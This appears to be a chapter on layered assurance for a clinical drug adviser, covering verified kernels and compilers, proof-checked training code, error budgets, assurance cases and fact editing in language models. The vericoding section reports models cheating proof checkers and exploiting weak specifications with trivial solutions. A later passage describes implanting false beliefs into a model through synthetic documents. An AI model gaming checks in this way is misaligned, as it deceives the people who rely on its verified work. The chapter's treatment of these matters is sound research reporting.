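In 2009 the seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. The compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, is a large program with bugs of its own. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs for three years and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*). If a compiler dropped the line that resets i, Maya would get the wrong answer even though the source code had been proved correct.

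CompCert is a C compiler that Leroy wrote and proved correct using the Coq proof assistant, as he explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. It translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, each with a formal semantics. Each translation pass is proved to preserve the program's meaning, and these proofs combine in the same way as the two stages of the seL4 proof. Safety properties proved for the source code therefore also hold for the compiled code.

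The test results support the proof. Yang and colleagues, quoted in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, write that the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 was the only compiler they tested in which their tool could not find wrong-code errors. They had used about six years of processor time looking for them.

According to CompCert's documentation, the system's ordinary assembler and linker perform the last steps, which have no proof, and the guarantee applies only to whole programs compiled by CompCert. A developer who links the adviser to a library compiled with another compiler therefore loses the guarantee for the combined program.

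The seL4 team instead checks the output of an ordinary compiler. For some types of processor, an automatic tool proves that the kernel's machine code matches its C code. Like the certificates described earlier, this proof covers only one compiled program, not the compiler's other output. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the team no longer needs to trust the compiler in these cases. The team still assumes that the hardware, assembly code and start-up code are correct, and that no device bypasses the processor and overwrites the kernel's memory.

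According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. Since then, users and developers have found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code, and in places where the assumptions about hardware and compilers were wrong. This is the project's own account, but it is what one would expect if the proof works and its assumptions are the weak points.

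### Programs that train and run learned models

A learned model also runs on software, and proofs can apply to that software. A simple layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x and computes max(0, Wx + b), where W and b are weights. Many such layers together define a function f_W from inputs to outputs, with W now standing for all the weights. The program that evaluates f_W for a given input is called inference code, and a proof of its correctness would establish this:

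- For every set of weights W and every input x, the program outputs f_W(x).

The machine then computes the function that the weights define. The theorem does not show that this function is a good one, since it holds equally for a well-trained model, a badly trained one and one with random weights, just as the adviser's proof holds for any knowledge base. If a network trained on past prescriptions gives amoxicillin a safety score of 0.97 for Ann, who is allergic to penicillin, the proof still holds, because it establishes only that the weights imply that score.

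Training code could also be proved correct, and its bugs are particularly hard to notice. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model performs on its data. It repeatedly computes the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each weight changes. If the code computes the gradient wrongly, the model may simply learn badly, and its developers may blame the data or the design of the network.

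Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, wrote a training system, Certigrad, in the Lean proof assistant. They illustrate the method with the function log(1 + eˣ). If a programmer writes its gradient as 1/(1 + eˣ), the attempt to prove it correct reduces to the goal 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false unless x = 0. The right-hand side is the correct gradient, so the programmer can read the fix from the failed proof.

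Certigrad handles models that make random choices as they compute, so a single run gives only an estimate of the gradient. Its main theorem is that the estimates are right on average:

- E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the model's structure, θ its weights and X the values computed in a random run. The program bprop computes the estimate, cost is the loss for that run, E is the average over all runs, and ∇θ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The proof exposed two errors in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results, as well as conditions missing from the specification, such as the existence of certain integrals.

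The theorem does not guarantee that training will find good weights, or that a low loss means good advice. It also depends on mathematical axioms that the developers assumed. Selsam and colleagues point out that the harmless-looking axiom x/x = 1, without the condition that x is not 0, can be used to prove 0 = 1, and from that any statement about the program. Their first draft used axioms with missing conditions, which they later corrected.

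Certigrad was practical on a small scale. Selsam and colleagues used it to train a small image model on two processor cores. The model learned as well as the same model in TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning system, and each pass through the data took 7% longer. Much of this speed came from Eigen, an existing library for matrix arithmetic. The theorem applies to the running program only if Eigen's operations match the versions in the proof, and nobody had proved that they do.

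Large models make this gap wider. They usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of operations at once, using code that specialised compilers have rearranged for speed. CompCert does not generate code for GPUs. The original seL4 proof covers a kernel running on a single processor core, and Klein and colleagues write that proofs about concurrent programs are much harder than proofs about sequential ones. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a multi-core version of the proof as work in progress, although the kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code.

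### Floating-point arithmetic and runs that differ

Selsam and colleagues proved their theorem for real numbers, but computers approximate them with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order of additions and subtractions can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

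A GPU splits a long sum into parts and adds them in an order that can depend on timing or on how many other requests it is handling. Two runs with the same weights and the same input can therefore give slightly different numbers. This is usually harmless, but a language model chooses each word by scoring the possible next words, and if two scores are almost equal, a tiny difference can change which word it picks. The rest of the text may then differ too.

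A specification can deal with this in two ways. It can fix the order of every operation, so that only one result is correct down to the last digit. This makes runs repeatable but forbids many of the rearrangements that make the program fast. Or it can allow any result within some distance ε of f_W(x). Two runs that differ slightly can then both satisfy the specification, because refinement requires only that the specification allow each result.

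In the second approach, it is difficult to get a useful ε. When a program adds n numbers, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In the 32-bit format u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so for 10,000 numbers the bound is about 0.06% of that sum. Errors from one layer carry into the next, and the guaranteed bound for a deep network can be far larger than the actual errors. Even a small ε leaves some answers undetermined. If a model reports a drug as safe when its score exceeds 0.5, and ε is 0.001, the proof does not determine which answer the program will give for a true score of 0.5004.

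### AI systems that write verified programs

Writing proofs by hand is slow, but AI systems can now do some of it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it, a task they call vericoding. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages, Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean. Dafny and Verus leave most of the detailed reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to build more of the proof itself.

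Nine models each had five attempts at most of the tasks and received the error messages after each failure. An attempt succeeded if the proof checker accepted it and a separate script found no signs of cheating. Cheating was possible because these languages have commands that make the checker accept a statement without proof.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
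|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The rates in the last column combine the successes of nine models, so they overstate what a developer with one model could have expected. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must deal with machine-level details, such as numbers that grow too large to store. The low rate for Lean may reflect training on mathematical theorems rather than on programs.

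Some of the tasks resemble the arithmetic used in machine learning. About 600 specifications in each language came from the documentation of NumPy, a widely used library for calculations on arrays. The share of these solved by at least one model was 77.9% in Dafny, 55.8% in Verus and 7.6% in Lean, where the tasks used a feature that was new at the time. The tasks in the benchmark typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, so solving them is much easier than building a verified GPU library.

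Models have quickly improved at the narrower task of completing a proof for an existing program. DafnyBench is a collection of 782 Dafny programs with the verifier hints removed. The best model solved 68% of them in June 2024 and 89% in the 2025 study. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cautions that this test does not cover repairing a faulty specification or building proofs within a large existing codebase. All these results come from models released by 2025, and current models would probably do better.

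### The specification as the bottleneck

The abstract specification of seL4 took four person-months to write, while the proofs specific to the kernel took 11 person-years. If AI systems could produce proofs with almost no human effort, most of the work would disappear, but somebody would still have to decide what the kernel should do. A proof checker cannot settle that question, because it is a matter of validation.

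The main danger is a specification that is too weak. The adviser's minimum competency requirement rules out only false reports that a drug is safe, so a program that answers "unsafe" to every question satisfies it, with a one-line proof. A human programmer would not write such a program, because they know what the adviser is for. A language model might, if it gets credit whenever the checker accepts its work. Bursuc and colleagues found that models gave trivial solutions when specifications were weak. In a sample of successful solutions that the researchers inspected by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

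If a specification requires too much, an attempted proof will often reveal the problem by failing. Failed proofs exposed the problem with hill-climbing in KIV and the conditions missing from Certigrad. A specification that requires too little makes the proof easier, so a successful proof doesn't reveal the omission.

Klein and colleagues accept the objection that an implementation proof only shows that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that their abstract specification is about a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can examine it more easily. They can also prove properties of the specification, as they did with integrity. If integrity had been false, trying to prove it would have exposed a mistake in the specification that the refinement proof could not detect.

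Tests remain useful for the same reason. The seL4 developers still test verified code to confirm that the kernel does what they intended, not just what they specified. To test the adviser, a pharmacist could write down the correct answers for fifty patient-drug pairs without looking at the specification. A program that always answers "unsafe" would fail on the first patient who could safely take the drug.

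## How the layers combine and how far software verification reaches

The adviser can now have a checked drug list, a sound reasoning method and a proof about its code. Each is evidence about a single layer, and getting from them to a conclusion about Ann takes an argument. It needs four symbols:

- K is the knowledge base. If the method relies on the closed-world assumption, K includes the claim that no relevant fact is missing.
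- O is the encoded case, such as "the patient is Ann and the drug is doxycycline".
- φ is the program's output, such as "this drug is safe for this patient".
- Φ is the property wanted in the world, which is that the patient in the room is not allergic to any class the drug belongs to.

The argument has one premise for each layer:

1. Accuracy: K is true.
2. Representation: if φ is true, then Φ holds.
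3. Inference: whatever the method derives from K and O follows from them.
4. Mapping: O is true, and the doctor acts on φ as the claim that Φ holds.
5. Implementation: the program outputs φ only if the method derives φ from K and O.

Suppose the program outputs φ. Then the method derives φ (premise 5), so φ follows from K and O (premise 3). K and O are both true (premises 1 and 4), so φ is true and Φ holds (premise 2). The doctor takes φ to mean Φ and acts on it (premise 4), and is therefore right to do so.

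The argument needs all five premises. Suppose Ann's doctor is considering a tablet that combines a tetracycline with a penicillin. The adviser could wrongly report it as safe in five ways, each of which breaks only one premise:

- Accuracy: the knowledge base lists the tablet only as a tetracycline.
- Representation: the language allows one class per drug, so "safe" means only that Ann is not allergic to the class of the main ingredient.
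- Inference: the knowledge base lists both classes, but the method checks only the first.
- Mapping: the doctor has another patient's record open.
- Implementation: the method checks both classes, but a bug makes the program skip the second.

The doctor sees the word "safe" in all five cases and cannot tell them apart.

Each symbol must also have the same meaning in every premise. If the pharmacist uses "penicillin" for the whole family while a nurse uses it for one drug, the nurse may not record a penicillin allergy for a patient who reacted to amoxicillin. Each person's entries are correct by their own reading, but no single reading makes the whole knowledge base true and complete.

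The argument covers false outputs but not missing ones. A program that never reports any drug as safe cannot violate premise 5. To show that the adviser approves every drug it should, a developer would need the converse premises: K and O contain enough to imply φ whenever Φ holds, the method derives everything that follows from them, and the program outputs everything the method derives. A missing "safe" only deprives the patient of a useful drug, but for a program meant to raise an alarm, this second set of premises matters more than the first.

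### An error budget

In practice, any of the five premises may sometimes fail. An output is wrong if the program outputs φ and Φ is false. This can happen only if at least one premise fails, so the probability of a wrong output is at most the sum of the five failure probabilities. The values below are invented, and the two programs differ only in how many bugs they have.

| Layer | Careful program | Buggy program |
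|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Representation | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Inference | 0 | 0 |
| Mapping | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Implementation | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Bound on wrong outputs | 0.026 | 0.075 |
| Bound if the program were perfect | 0.025 | 0.025 |

A perfect proof of the careful program would lower the bound by about 4%. The clinic would gain far more by having a pharmacist recheck the drug list. A proof would lower the buggy program's bound by two thirds.

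The sum is valid however the failures are related. For the careful program, the probability that at least one premise fails is 0.0258 if the failures are independent and 0.01 if they overlap as much as possible. Wrong outputs can be rarer still, because a failed premise doesn't always cause one. For example, if the doctor opens the wrong record, the other patient may have the same allergies.

Adding up failure probabilities works well for five premises but badly for a thousand. *AI for software engineering* (2025) repeats a calculation by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. If each of 1,000 modules independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 5,000 modules it is below 1%. The failure probabilities of 1,000 modules add up to 1, so the sum puts no useful limit on the chance that at least one module is wrong.

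This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend the sum for general use, although they once did. The sum also makes any large argument look weak, and it doesn't account for why an argument has several parts. Two parts may be separate checks of the same claim. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods miss faults independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their confidence that the methods are independent. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone, so this step can also be too pessimistic.

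The five layers check different claims, so strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. For example, a better drug list cannot make up for opening the wrong record. Bloomfield and Rushby still consider the older calculations appropriate for some arguments in which every part is required. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests using the sum for small arguments whose parts all have high confidence.

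The budget is also limited because its probabilities are averages over the cases the program happens to meet. An attacker who knows about a bug can choose the case that triggers it, so a bug that affects one ordinary case in a million may affect every case the attacker sends. A proof covers all inputs, whoever chooses them, so verification is worth more for an operating-system kernel exposed to hostile programs than for an adviser used by one clinic.

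### What proof can settle in each layer

| Layer | What proof can settle | What needs observation or judgement | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the statements are consistent with each other | Whether they are true and complete | Reference works, expert review, sampling, patients' outcomes |
| Representation | Whether φ implies a formal version of Φ | Whether the formal version is what users need | Pairs of cases that need different answers, searches for hazards |
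| Inference | Whether the method is sound, is complete and finishes | Whether the logic suits the problem | Machine-checked proofs, certificates |
| Mapping | Whether units and ranges are handled consistently, and whether actions are safe if readings stay within stated errors | Whether symbols match the world and people understand the outputs | Calibration, tests with known inputs, watching users |
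| Implementation | Whether the code carries out the method | Whether the compiler, where unproved, and the hardware behave as assumed | Refinement proofs, tests, hardware checks |

Software verification can provide most of the assurance needed for the implementation layer, and the same proof tools can do so for the inference layer. In the other three layers, proofs can show whether descriptions are consistent with one another, but people have to check them against the world.

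A system can thus go wrong because the program doesn't match its specification or because the specification doesn't match the world. Formal proof can almost eliminate the first problem but can do little about the second. In a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, a developer of statistical software already divided errors into bugs and mistakes in the specification. After ten years of such work, the developer could not recall one case in which a correctness proof would have been useful.

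An accident at a chemical reactor shows how the second gap can cause harm. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) retells the case from a 1986 article by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A computer controlled the reaction by adding small amounts of a catalyst. The requirement for emergencies was "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The engineers who wrote it meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor. The programmers took it to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve, so the program left it open and the reactor overheated.

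The program did keep its variables unchanged, so a proof of that property would have succeeded. In the terms of the joining argument, φ was true but did not guarantee Φ. An engineer could have found the mistake quickly by asking the programmers which variables they meant.

Verification can still help when a program receives bad data. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. By Shaw's summary, the company first explained that it had validated the code in February and had released only data since then. Tests of the February release could not cover a file that did not yet exist. A proof that the code could read any file without crashing would have covered it, just as the adviser's proof covers any knowledge base. But no proof about the code could show that a configuration file describes the right threats.

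### Fetzer's objection

In *Program Verification*, first published in 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer (2001) made a famous objection to program verification. He argued that mathematical proof applies to algorithms and to programs for abstract machines, whose rules are true by definition. A running program is a physical process, so whether a chip adds one to a number when instructed to is a causal question that only observation can answer. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

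The article caused an uproar. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, objects that Fetzer was wrong to think verification is meant to guarantee correctness absolutely. As Ladkin (2019) remembers it in *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Fetzer claimed that program verification is impossible and that the US government should stop funding it. Ladkin refutes the first claim by pointing out that every program satisfies a specification that is always true, and that the proof takes one step. Researchers had also been proving small programs correct for decades. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates Alan Turing's first such proof to 1948.

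Ladkin's reply refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but only by using a specification that requires nothing. If the specification requires something physical, such as the word "unsafe" appearing on a screen, the proof needs a premise about the machine, and Fetzer is right that observation has to support that premise. The stronger reply, made in the letter, is that this is true but does not matter much. The seL4 developers, for example, openly list their assumptions about hardware.

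A proof also leaves the remaining doubt with the processor instead of the program, and evidence about the processor is easier to get. Only the clinic's staff would ever test the adviser's page counter, and most of their patients would not trigger its bug, whereas everyone who owns the same model of processor tests its addition circuit all day. If the processor errs in one run in a billion, the implementation entry in the error budget is 10⁻⁹ instead of 0, which makes no practical difference while the other entries add up to 0.025.

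In a later blog post, egdaylight complains that the vast majority of verification researchers have not taken Fetzer's objection seriously. The complaint is fair where a researcher calls a system "proved correct" without naming the machine model the proof assumes, but it doesn't show that such proofs are of little use.

### Possibly perfect software

The value of 0.001 for implementation could mean that the program has a bug that affects one case in a thousand, or that there is one chance in a thousand that it has any bug at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, build a theory of certification on this difference. They point out that most software assurance consists of examining requirements, specifications and code. This gives confidence that the software has no faults, but people care about how often it fails.

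Let c be the probability that a program has no fault that could cause a serious failure. Let q be the probability that the program fails on a randomly chosen use if it does have such a fault. A fault-free program never fails, so:

- P(failure on one use) = (1 − c)q
- P(no failure in n independent uses) = c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term of the second formula does not depend on n. Suppose q is one in 10,000 and people use the program a million times. A program that certainly has a fault will almost certainly fail at some point. If c is 0.9, the program has a 90% chance of never failing, however much people use it. Software with such a chance of never failing is called "possibly perfect".

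Confidence in the absence of faults also reduces the testing needed. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes how early regulators of nuclear protection systems in effect assumed that the software was faulty (c = 0) and demanded enough testing to show that q was below one in 1,000. If they had accepted a c of 0.9, testing to one in 100 would have given the same failure probability. By the 3/n rule, that requires about 300 failure-free tests instead of 3,000.

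Aircraft need more than this because regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. The Airbus A320 series had made over 150 million flights by 2019. A c of 0.9 would leave about one aircraft type in ten with a dangerous fault, so regulators also need evidence that a faulty type would rarely fail, which comes from flying without failures. A theorem by Strigini and Povyakalo shows that, even in the worst case, if c is above 0.9 and the aircraft has already completed a tenth of the n flights without failure, the chance of completing the rest without failure is well above c.

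Test flights number only about a thousand, far fewer than a tenth of 150 million. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, not in the type's whole life. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. They consider it ethical for the first passengers to face a higher estimated risk than later ones because the risk is already tolerable at the start.

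The weakest part of the theory is the value of c, which depends on judgement. Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating it by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had passed a given set of checks would ever fail because of a certain kind of fault, or by counting how many such systems had never failed in use. They conceded that both methods have weaknesses.

A formal proof raises c but does not make the world more predictable. Klein told MIRI that even a perfect system fails if someone drops it into a volcano. He added that verification may not be worthwhile where the best possible program could be right only half the time, and that it is most useful where people can state the requirements precisely.

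For the same reason, the idea of possible perfection fits some layers better than others. A proof, a program or a fixed list of 2,000 drugs can be entirely correct, so it makes sense to ask how likely that is. But nurses will sometimes open the wrong record, so c is 0 for the mapping premise and only the frequency of the mistake matters. With enough patients, the adviser as a whole will therefore eventually give a wrong answer, however good the proof of its code.

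### Assurance cases

Engineers combine such different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a stated property. The top claim is that the system has this property. Each step in the argument supports a claim with more specific subclaims, and evidence supports the lowest subclaims. For the adviser, the top claim is that it meets its minimum competency requirement, and the five premises are the subclaims. A pharmacist's signed review supports accuracy, and a refinement proof supports implementation.

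In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building assurance cases, assessors first check whether the argument is sound. Each step above the evidence should be deductive, so that a claim must be true if its subclaims are. The lowest claims rest directly on evidence, which can support them only with some degree of confidence. Assessors estimate probabilities only after accepting the logic, because an invalid argument gives no reason to trust a high probability.

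Many steps also have a side-claim, which states when the step is valid. For example, a proof about the adviser's source code supports a claim about the running program only if the compiled code matches the source. The side-claim makes this condition part of the argument, so somebody has to supply evidence for it. The proof stays outside the argument, and specialists check it by their own methods. The case has to show only that the proof is the right one and applies to this version of the program.

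Extra steps can strengthen an assurance case, even though each one adds a possible error, because people can check two small steps much more reliably than one large one. For example, the aviation software standard DO-178C allows less critical software to go straight from high-level requirements to code, but adds a level of detailed requirements in between for more critical software.

Developers must also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a step or a piece of evidence might be wrong. For example, "The pharmacist's review predates the latest delivery of drugs" is a defeater for the claim that the adviser is accurate. The developers can answer it with a new review, change the system to refuse drugs added since the last review, or accept the remaining risk and record why. A proof checker would not find this defeater, because the code contains nothing about the delivery.

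### Choosing how much confidence to buy

Shaw thinks software engineers pay too much attention to whether code meets its specification and too little to whether the finished system suits its purpose. Much of what makes a system suitable is tacit: nobody has written it down, and people may not know they rely on it. She visited a chemical plant that had moved its operators into a central control room with data from the whole site. The room gave them less control than the managers expected, because experienced operators had noticed problems early from a new smell or a change of sound while walking around the plant. A specification based on the instrument readings would have left these signals out, and proving that the software met it would not have revealed the omission.

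Shaw applies the same point to AI tools that turn a request in ordinary language directly into a program. These tools skip the step of showing that the specification matches the request, which is where the reactor's engineers and programmers went wrong.

Shaw proposes deciding, for each project, which properties matter and how much confidence each one needs, then getting that confidence at the lowest cost. Developers would record what they know as "credentials", each giving a property, its value, how credible the value is, and where it came from. For the adviser, one credential might be that the drug list has no known errors, with high credibility, from a pharmacist's review. Another might be that doctors open the wrong record once in 500 visits, with low credibility, from a small survey. Shaw would also like a "field guide" that compares assurance techniques by cost, coverage and the confidence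 they give.

This fits the error budget well, because both direct effort to the layer where it reduces the most risk. A clinic with the two credentials above should probably improve how doctors identify patients before it pays for a proof of the code. But Shaw's scheme is harder to calculate with, because ratings such as "high" and "low" cannot be added up. She also leaves the field guide and the method for choosing techniques as open problems. Her preference for software that is good enough depends on somebody noticing and correcting its mistakes, and she accepts that the required confidence should rise as systems become more automated and their failures more serious. If the clinic let the adviser approve prescriptions without a doctor, the same wrong "safe" would reach the patient unchecked.

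## What becomes of the layers in a learned model

Suppose the clinic replaces the adviser with a large language model. The doctor pastes in Ann's record, which mentions her penicillin allergy, and asks whether she can take amoxicillin. The model replies that she can't, because amoxicillin is a penicillin. The adviser gave the same answer but reached it differently. A language model builds its answer one likely token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.

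Implementation is still a separate layer. A programmer who knows nothing about drugs can test whether the software computes the function defined by the weights, or, for a small system like Certigrad, prove much of this. The other four layers no longer have parts of their own, because training produced them all at once by adjusting the same weights. There is no line class(amoxicillin, penicillin) for a pharmacist to check. No developer decided whether the model should distinguish a rash from a near-fatal reaction. Nobody stated a rule of inference, and no table translates "PCN" into "penicillin", although a current model probably reads the abbreviation correctly.

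If the model wrongly approves amoxicillin, the doctor can't open a file to see which of the four layers failed. But the doctor can ask the model what class amoxicillin belongs to. If it answers "penicillin", it had the fact available and failed to use it. If it answers "tetracycline", it has the fact wrong. Researchers have spent several years on more careful versions of this question.

### Weights as a database

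Many people think of a language model as a compressed database. *Virtual Machinations* (Meijer, 2024) describes the weights as the data and the query engine as a function, *next*, that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. If this were right, a language model would have a knowledge base and an inference engine, and most of the earlier methods would apply.

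Meijer describes several ways in which a language model differs from a database. A database gives the same answer every time, but the software running a language model usually samples from the model's probabilities, so two doctors who ask the same question may get different answers. A database returns nothing when it has no matching record, whereas a language model can always produce another token and often generates a plausible but invented answer when it should indicate that it has none. Some knowledge, such as today's weather or Ann's private record, is not in the weights and has to go into the prompt.

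Even then, the model may not use what it receives. In Meijer's example, a weather tool returns a temperature of 10,000°F for Palo Alto, and the model silently reports 100°F because that fits what it learned in training. The correction looks sensible here, but in a clinic the same behaviour could remove a true but surprising entry from a patient's record. Meijer proposes giving the model only the name of a variable, while ordinary software keeps the value and shows it to the user. He ultimately prefers to call the model part of a "neural computer", in which the model predicts the next instruction and other software carries it out.

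A more basic problem for assurance is that whatever rules of inference a language model follows are in its weights, along with its facts. In the adviser, a pharmacist can delete a fact and leave the engine unchanged. The software that multiplies a language model's matrices contains no rule about allergies or anything else, so it is closer to the processor the adviser runs on than to the adviser's engine.

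Accuracy is also harder to estimate for a language model than for a knowledge graph. An assessor can sample a graph's stored triples directly, but can only test a language model by asking it questions, and the error rate depends on which questions are asked. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) kept only the test questions that each model could already answer. For GPT-3, these were 94% of the questions linked to people and things with much-viewed Wikipedia pages, 74% of those linked to randomly chosen ones, and 55% of those linked to recently changed facts. Newer models would do better, but a low error rate on common antibiotics would still be poor evidence of accuracy on a rare one.

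### Where a model stores a fact

Some researchers have looked inside the network for the missing line of the knowledge base. In most language models, each token has a list of numbers, called an activation, which changes as it passes through a stack of network layers (these are not the five layers of assurance). In each network layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a component called an MLP transforms each token's numbers separately.

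*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method that runs the model three times. Suppose the model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
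3. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one activation to its value from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information about the fact.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in the 15th network layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle of the network store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model processes the subject's name.

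To test this, they tried to rewrite individual facts. They treated one matrix W in an MLP as a memory. Given a vector k that stands for the subject, the product Wk is a vector that carries what the model recalls about it. To make the model recall a new vector v for that subject, they replaced W with:

- Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C describes which vectors are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other memories small. The method, called ROME, worked well on the edited statements themselves. On a test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards.

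A pharmacist who corrects a fact in a language model may succeed without editing the place where the fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and then edited each fact at several depths. Tracing suggested that many of the facts were stored well outside the range of network layers that people usually edit. If editing worked by replacing the stored fact, it should have worked best where tracing had found the fact. But at the sixth network layer, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of network layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

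Hase and colleagues' edits scored above 96% on average at every depth they tried except the last, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was. Similarly, a programmer could make the adviser print "unsafe" for amoxicillin by changing the code that writes to the screen, even though the drug list is stored elsewhere. The researchers still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to find where information about a fact passes through the model, but an editor can't use it to choose where to make a change.

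### What follows from an edited fact

When a pharmacist moves a drug to another class in the adviser's knowledge base, the answers for every patient change because the engine derives them from the new entry. Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing a fact in a language model also changes the answers that depend on it. In one example, they added a sibling for the musician Prince. They counted only successful edits and questions that the model could answer before the edit. The table shows results for GPT-2 with three editing methods, including ROME.

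| What they tested | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is now the new sibling's sibling | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A further fact about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Another route to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Facts that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

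Larger models did better, but average scores across all the models and criteria ranged from only 38% to 66%. In at least 68% of the failures that Cohen and colleagues inspected, the model gave a new wrong answer or declined to answer. Stating the new fact in the prompt beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and 29 on another.

Those models are now several generations old. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, repeated the comparison on Llama 3.3 70B with better methods. They implanted 24 false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To test whether a claim had spread, they gave the model tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

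AlphaEdit, a recent descendant of ROME, still failed these tests. A persuasive prompt passed them, but the model often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it. The third method passed the tests and withstood opposing arguments for most claims. It fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents, including invented news articles and textbooks, all written as if the claim were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

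So it is now possible to change a fact in a language model and have the consequences follow, but the method that works is more like retraining the model than correcting an entry. One exception is a model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law to solve physics problems, yet correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether such a model's knowledge includes the inverse cube law, whereas the same question about the adviser has a yes-or-no answer.

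### One fact in two directions

Like Rushby's temperature formula, the adviser's entry class(amoxicillin, penicillin) can be used in both directions, to find the class of amoxicillin and to include amoxicillin in a list of penicillins.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than any other. The facts were fictitious so that they could not have appeared elsewhere in the models' training data.

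The failure depends heavily on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM scored about 80% on one reversal test, while Llama, which has a different training objective, scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues improved performance by also training on the text backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in words hidden anywhere in a text, are much less affected than models that only predict the next token.

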